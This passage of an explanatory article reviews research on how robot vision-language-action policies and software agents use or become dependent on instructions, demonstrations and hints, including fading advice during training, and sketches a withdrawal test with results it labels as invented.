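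Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy neglect its instructions. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task, so the policy could have learned to identify the task from the square alone. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. This is probably because the original model could already use instructions, so learning to use the square would have reduced its error only slightly. Whether a policy neglects a cue may therefore depend on which cue it learns to use first, as well as on whether the cue is redundant.

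### Words that lead to the wrong place

In one test in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and then told a robot to pick it up. The robot reached to where the bottle usually was and closed its gripper on nothing. It could have been responding to either the instruction or the rest of the scene, since both were the same as in training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these explanations by testing six policies in two ways. First, they kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Then they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, still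 went where the scene's usual task required. The other three, π0.5 and two versions of π0, mostly went where the newly requested object had stood in training, although it was now somewhere else. This shows that the first three ignored the instruction, while the other three used it to recall a location from training instead of to find the object.

The words of an instruction can influence π0.5's actions directly or through its processing of the image, where they help pick out the named object. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 could often find the object, but the direct route usually sent it to the old place. In the original scenes, where the object had not been moved, blocking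 the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Training did not favor finding the object over going to its remembered place, because both led to the same movement.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7, reacted relatively little when instructions named objects that were not there, but strongly to empty instructions and direction words. A robot asked for a missing object should stop or ask a question. Ordinary imitation learning is unlikely to teach this, because the demonstrations show people completing tasks rather than declining them.

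### When the words contradict the demonstration

The policies described so far were given demonstrations only during training. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that also receives demonstrations of a new task just before attempting it, as a tennis player might watch a coach's serve. JEDI compresses each recording into eight short summaries. During training, these summaries must help predict what the robot's camera will see at the next important moment, such as a grasp, and must do so better than summaries of a different task or of the same task done differently. The comparison method had the same design and data, but it learned to compress the recordings only by predicting the robot's actions.

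In one set of simulated tasks, the robot had to put two objects into a container, and the demonstrations showed them going in a particular order. When the instruction didn't mention this order, JEDI still followed it in 84.1 per cent of attempts. The comparison method did so in 52.2 per cent, which is close to chance.

The researchers then stated the order in the instruction. Each cell below covers 80 attempts, and the first two rows combine results for two kinds of wording.

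| Attempts completed in the instructed order (%) | JEDI | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.5 | – |
| Demonstrations in the same order | 71.3 | 67.5 |
| Demonstrations in the opposite order | 78.8 | 45.0 |

The contradiction did not detectably worsen JEDI's performance, but it caused the comparison method to succeed 18 fewer times out of 80. JEDI even did better with contradictory demonstrations than with none, presumably because they still showed how to grasp and place the objects.

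A policy that ignored the demonstrations could also have done well in the last row, because Liang and colleagues counted only the instructed order as a success. JEDI was not ignoring them, since it scored 84.1 per cent when the instruction did not specify the order. The comparison method's failures are harder to interpret, because dropping an object and copying the demonstrated order both counted as failures. The test also used only two pairs of objects. In another test, a real two-armed robot was told to take a green object first, after eight demonstrations in which a red one came first. JEDI succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and the comparison method in 5, but this is too few attempts to show which method is better.

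Following the stated order was right here because either order would fill the container, and a person who states an order probably wants it. A demonstration always includes details the demonstrator didn't care about. But sometimes only the demonstrated order works. For example, a robot told to put a cup in a drawer and then open the drawer should open it first, or ask.

Instructions are also a more reliable guide to what someone wants than to where things are. If a user asks for the milk on the left and the only milk is on the right, the robot should normally fetch it from the right. The policies that reached for an object's old place went wrong because they relied on the instruction for its location instead of the camera image. Liang and colleagues add that a robot that follows demonstrations will also follow harmful ones, so its operators must control who can supply them. Operators must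 also control who can give the robot instructions.

### Removing help from a robot

JEDI also provides a fairly direct test of guidance dependence. The researchers trained one version with the instruction left empty in half of the examples, and another that always had instructions. With instructions and eight demonstrations, the two versions succeeded about equally often, in 80.2 and 78.2 per cent of attempts. Without instructions and with one demonstration, the version trained partly without instructions reached the demonstrated goal in 74.9 per cent of attempts and the other in only 45.1 per cent, a difference that testing only with instructions would have almost entirely missed.

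Those instructions named the whole task. The evidence that policies become dependent on step-by-step instructions is weaker. In the October kitchen experiment by Kim and colleagues, policies did far better when given the steps than when given only the overall task, but a long task is harder for anyone without a reminder of what comes next. To show that the steps had made a policy dependent, the researchers would need to compare it with a policy that had learned without the steps.

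Tang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ResCue*, made a comparison of this kind with a different sort of help. Their system turns the instruction into a mask that marks the target object in the camera image, and updates the mask as the robot moves. Average success on 15 simulated tasks was:

| Training | Test | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the mask | Updated mask | 56.5 |
| With the mask | Mask from the first image only | 49.1 |
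| With the mask | No mask | 46.9 |
| With the mask | Mask on the wrong object | 24.6 |
| Without the mask | No mask | 33.1 |

The policy seems to have depended partly on the mask, since removing it lowered the score by 9.6 points. The policy still scored 13.8 points higher than one trained without a mask, so training with the mask seems to have taught it something it retained after the mask was removed. The wrong mask lowered the score much more than having no mask did, so a policy that relies on guidance also needs that guidance to be reliable. Spoken steps might have a different effect, because a mask shows where to act but not which step comes next.

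Other engineers use a language model to instruct the robot as it works. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, directs a version of π0.5 and can look up short clips of a demonstration. On familiar scenes with changed instructions, the system succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. On its own, the same version of π0.5 succeeded in 42 to 71 per cent. The gap doesn't measure the benefit of instructions alone, because the language model can also move the arm by other means and retry after a failure. The researchers also told the language model which parts of the demonstration no longer applied, so it didn't have to resolve the conflict that JEDI faced.

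Bao and colleagues also report scores of only 1 to 2 per cent for another version of π0.5 on these tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the test, π0.5 averaged 29.6 per cent, so a single low score should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

### Fading hints for software agents

Software agents often learn by trial and error with written advice in their prompts. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, while gradually removing the advice. The agent could use up to six files of advice in the first third of training, three in the second and none in the last. They regularly compared the agent's results with and without each file and kept only the files that still helped.

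The agent whose advice was faded during training succeeded in 86.3 per cent of tasks with the advice and 87.9 per cent without it. Two versions that kept all their advice throughout training lost 12.3 and 13.3 percentage points when it was removed. An agent trained without advice, using an earlier method, succeeded in 78.2 per cent of tasks, so the agent with faded advice avoided dependence and also outperformed the earlier method.

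Fading the advice was not enough by itself. When the researchers chose the files at random instead of by usefulness, the agent scored 76.6 per cent with advice and 62.9 per cent without it, well below the agent that had never received any. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the main method again did slightly better without advice, but by only 3 tasks out of 128.

The content of the help matters too. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, used different kinds of hints to train agents to repair software. Some hints nearly gave the answer, down to the names of the functions to change. Others explained a repair strategy and why it applied but left the agent to find and write the code. When tested without hints on three sets of new problems, agents trained with strategies solved 38.3 per cent on average, those trained without hints solved 35.3 per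 cent, and those trained with near-answers solved 32.7 per cent.

The agents given near-answers had succeeded much more often during training, so this is the same kind of reversal as in the human experiments with physical guidance. But the agents without hints had twice as many training attempts as the others, which may explain why the near-answer agents fell behind them. The comparison between the two kinds of hint is fairer, but the researchers trained each kind of agent only once.

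The training method, called GRPO, helps explain how a hint can be too good. The agent makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If r is the reward for one attempt, the size of the correction depends on

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. The same is true if every attempt fails. For eight independent attempts with a chance p of success, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

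| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance that the group is useful for learning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

A hint that raises an agent's success rate from 5 to 50 per cent gives it more to learn from, while one that raises the rate from 50 to 95 per cent gives it less. In the software experiment, 46.5 per cent of groups contained both successes and failures with strategy hints, compared with 39.0 per cent with near-answers. The near-answers also shortened the agents' attempts by 40.8 per cent, partly because the agents no longer had to find the faulty code, a task they later had to do without hints.

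*SPROUT* (2026) reports that agents often recite a hint from the prompt or use it to justify later actions. If engineers then delete the hint and train on the rest of the record, the agent learns to respond to a message that isn't there. SPROUT avoids this by writing the guidance as one of the agent's own steps. *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) describes training on records with the hints deleted, which could leave references to the missing hints.

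*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives examples of trained agents that cite policies or prompt instructions missing from their input. Some of these agents completed their tasks anyway, so a test that measures only success would miss the problem.

### How this compares with faded feedback

The agents probably have the same problem as the human learners in the two-cue model. In that model, when one cue removes the error, no error is left to drive learning of anything else. As with faded feedback in people, SKILL0's agent may have scored well partly because the test resembled its most recent practice.

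But the human studies and the SKILL0 experiment faded different things. In most of the human studies, learners stopped hearing how an attempt had gone. SKILL0's agent kept receiving a reward that depended on success, and lost only the advice given before and during the task. That is closer to withdrawing a coach's prompt before each golf swing, which the two-cue model describes but the human experiments on feedback schedules did not test. The agent results therefore support fading prompts more than withholding scores, and they don't strengthen the case for a general rule that frequent feedback harms people's learning.

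Dependence may also be less of a problem for a robot than for a person, because a robot can have a language model with it whenever it works, while a tennis player can't take the coach onto court. In the full version of the method used in the repair experiment, another model had also improved the software agent's tools and automatic reminders during training. Taking these away afterwards lowered scores by 4.7 to 7.7 points, and the researchers recommend leaving them in place.

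Permanent help still has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues found that an agent that kept its advice had to process almost six times as much text at each step as their own agent. A robot's instructor can also be slow, lose its connection or give a wrong instruction. Whether to train for independence depends on how often these problems occur and how much damage they do. Dependence may hardly matter for a robot arm beside a reliable computer, but a robot working where connections fail should be able to finish a task, or at least stop safely, by itself.

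### A withdrawal test for a robot

A good test would use tasks with several steps, such as opening a cabinet, putting a bowl inside and closing it. Each scene should allow several different tasks, so that the robot can't guess the goal from the arrangement of objects. All policies would start from the same model and learn from the same demonstrations, with a sentence stating the overall goal. They would differ only in the steps:

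- One group hears every step throughout training.
- A second hears every step at first and none by the end.
- A third never hears the steps.

Every policy also needs the same record of its recent actions. Without one, a policy might fail only because its input doesn't show whether the bowl is already in the cabinet.

The engineer would test the first two groups with the goal and the steps, and all three groups with the goal alone. The goal sentence stays in because an empty instruction may be unlike anything in the policy's training data, and the policy could fail for that reason alone. The policies don't learn during the test, so the engineer can test each one on every version without the practice effects that complicate such designs in people. The engineer also doesn't need to wait a day, because a policy that isn't being trained doesn't forget overnight.

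Invented results might look like this:

| Success (%) | Goal and steps | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Steps throughout training | 80 | 35 |
| Steps faded during training | 78 | 62 |
| No steps in training | – | 50 |

The first group loses 45 points when the steps stop and does 15 points worse than the group that never heard them, so in this example constant help has impaired learning. If the first group had scored 50 without the steps, matching the other group, the steps would have helped while they were given and done no harm afterwards. A score of 60 would mean that the first group had learned from the steps, even though it still did better with them.

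A policy that ignores language would perform just as well without step-by-step instructions, so it would appear independent of them. Engineers can test for this by changing the goal sentence but not the scene, and checking whether the robot acts differently. Moving the target object without changing the sentence would show whether the policy locates the object or has memorized its position.

A success rate alone doesn't show why a robot failed. *RoboFollow* (2026) scores whether a robot attempts the right thing separately from whether it succeeds. Here the engineer could record the first object the robot touches, the number of steps it completes in a workable order and whether it finishes the task. A robot that chooses the right bowl but drops it needs better grasping, while one that puts the bowl down in front of a closed cabinet has probably lost track of the steps.

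Each group should contain several separately trained policies. Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each policy makes 200 attempts, which adds a sampling error of about 3.5 points. With five policies per group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of √(2 × (5² + 3.5²) / 5), or about 3.9 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the 15-point gap in the example.

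In another condition, the instructor would give the first step and then go silent, to imitate a lost connection. Here the engineer should count unsafe stops separately from other failures, since leaving a cabinet open does less harm than dropping a bowl.
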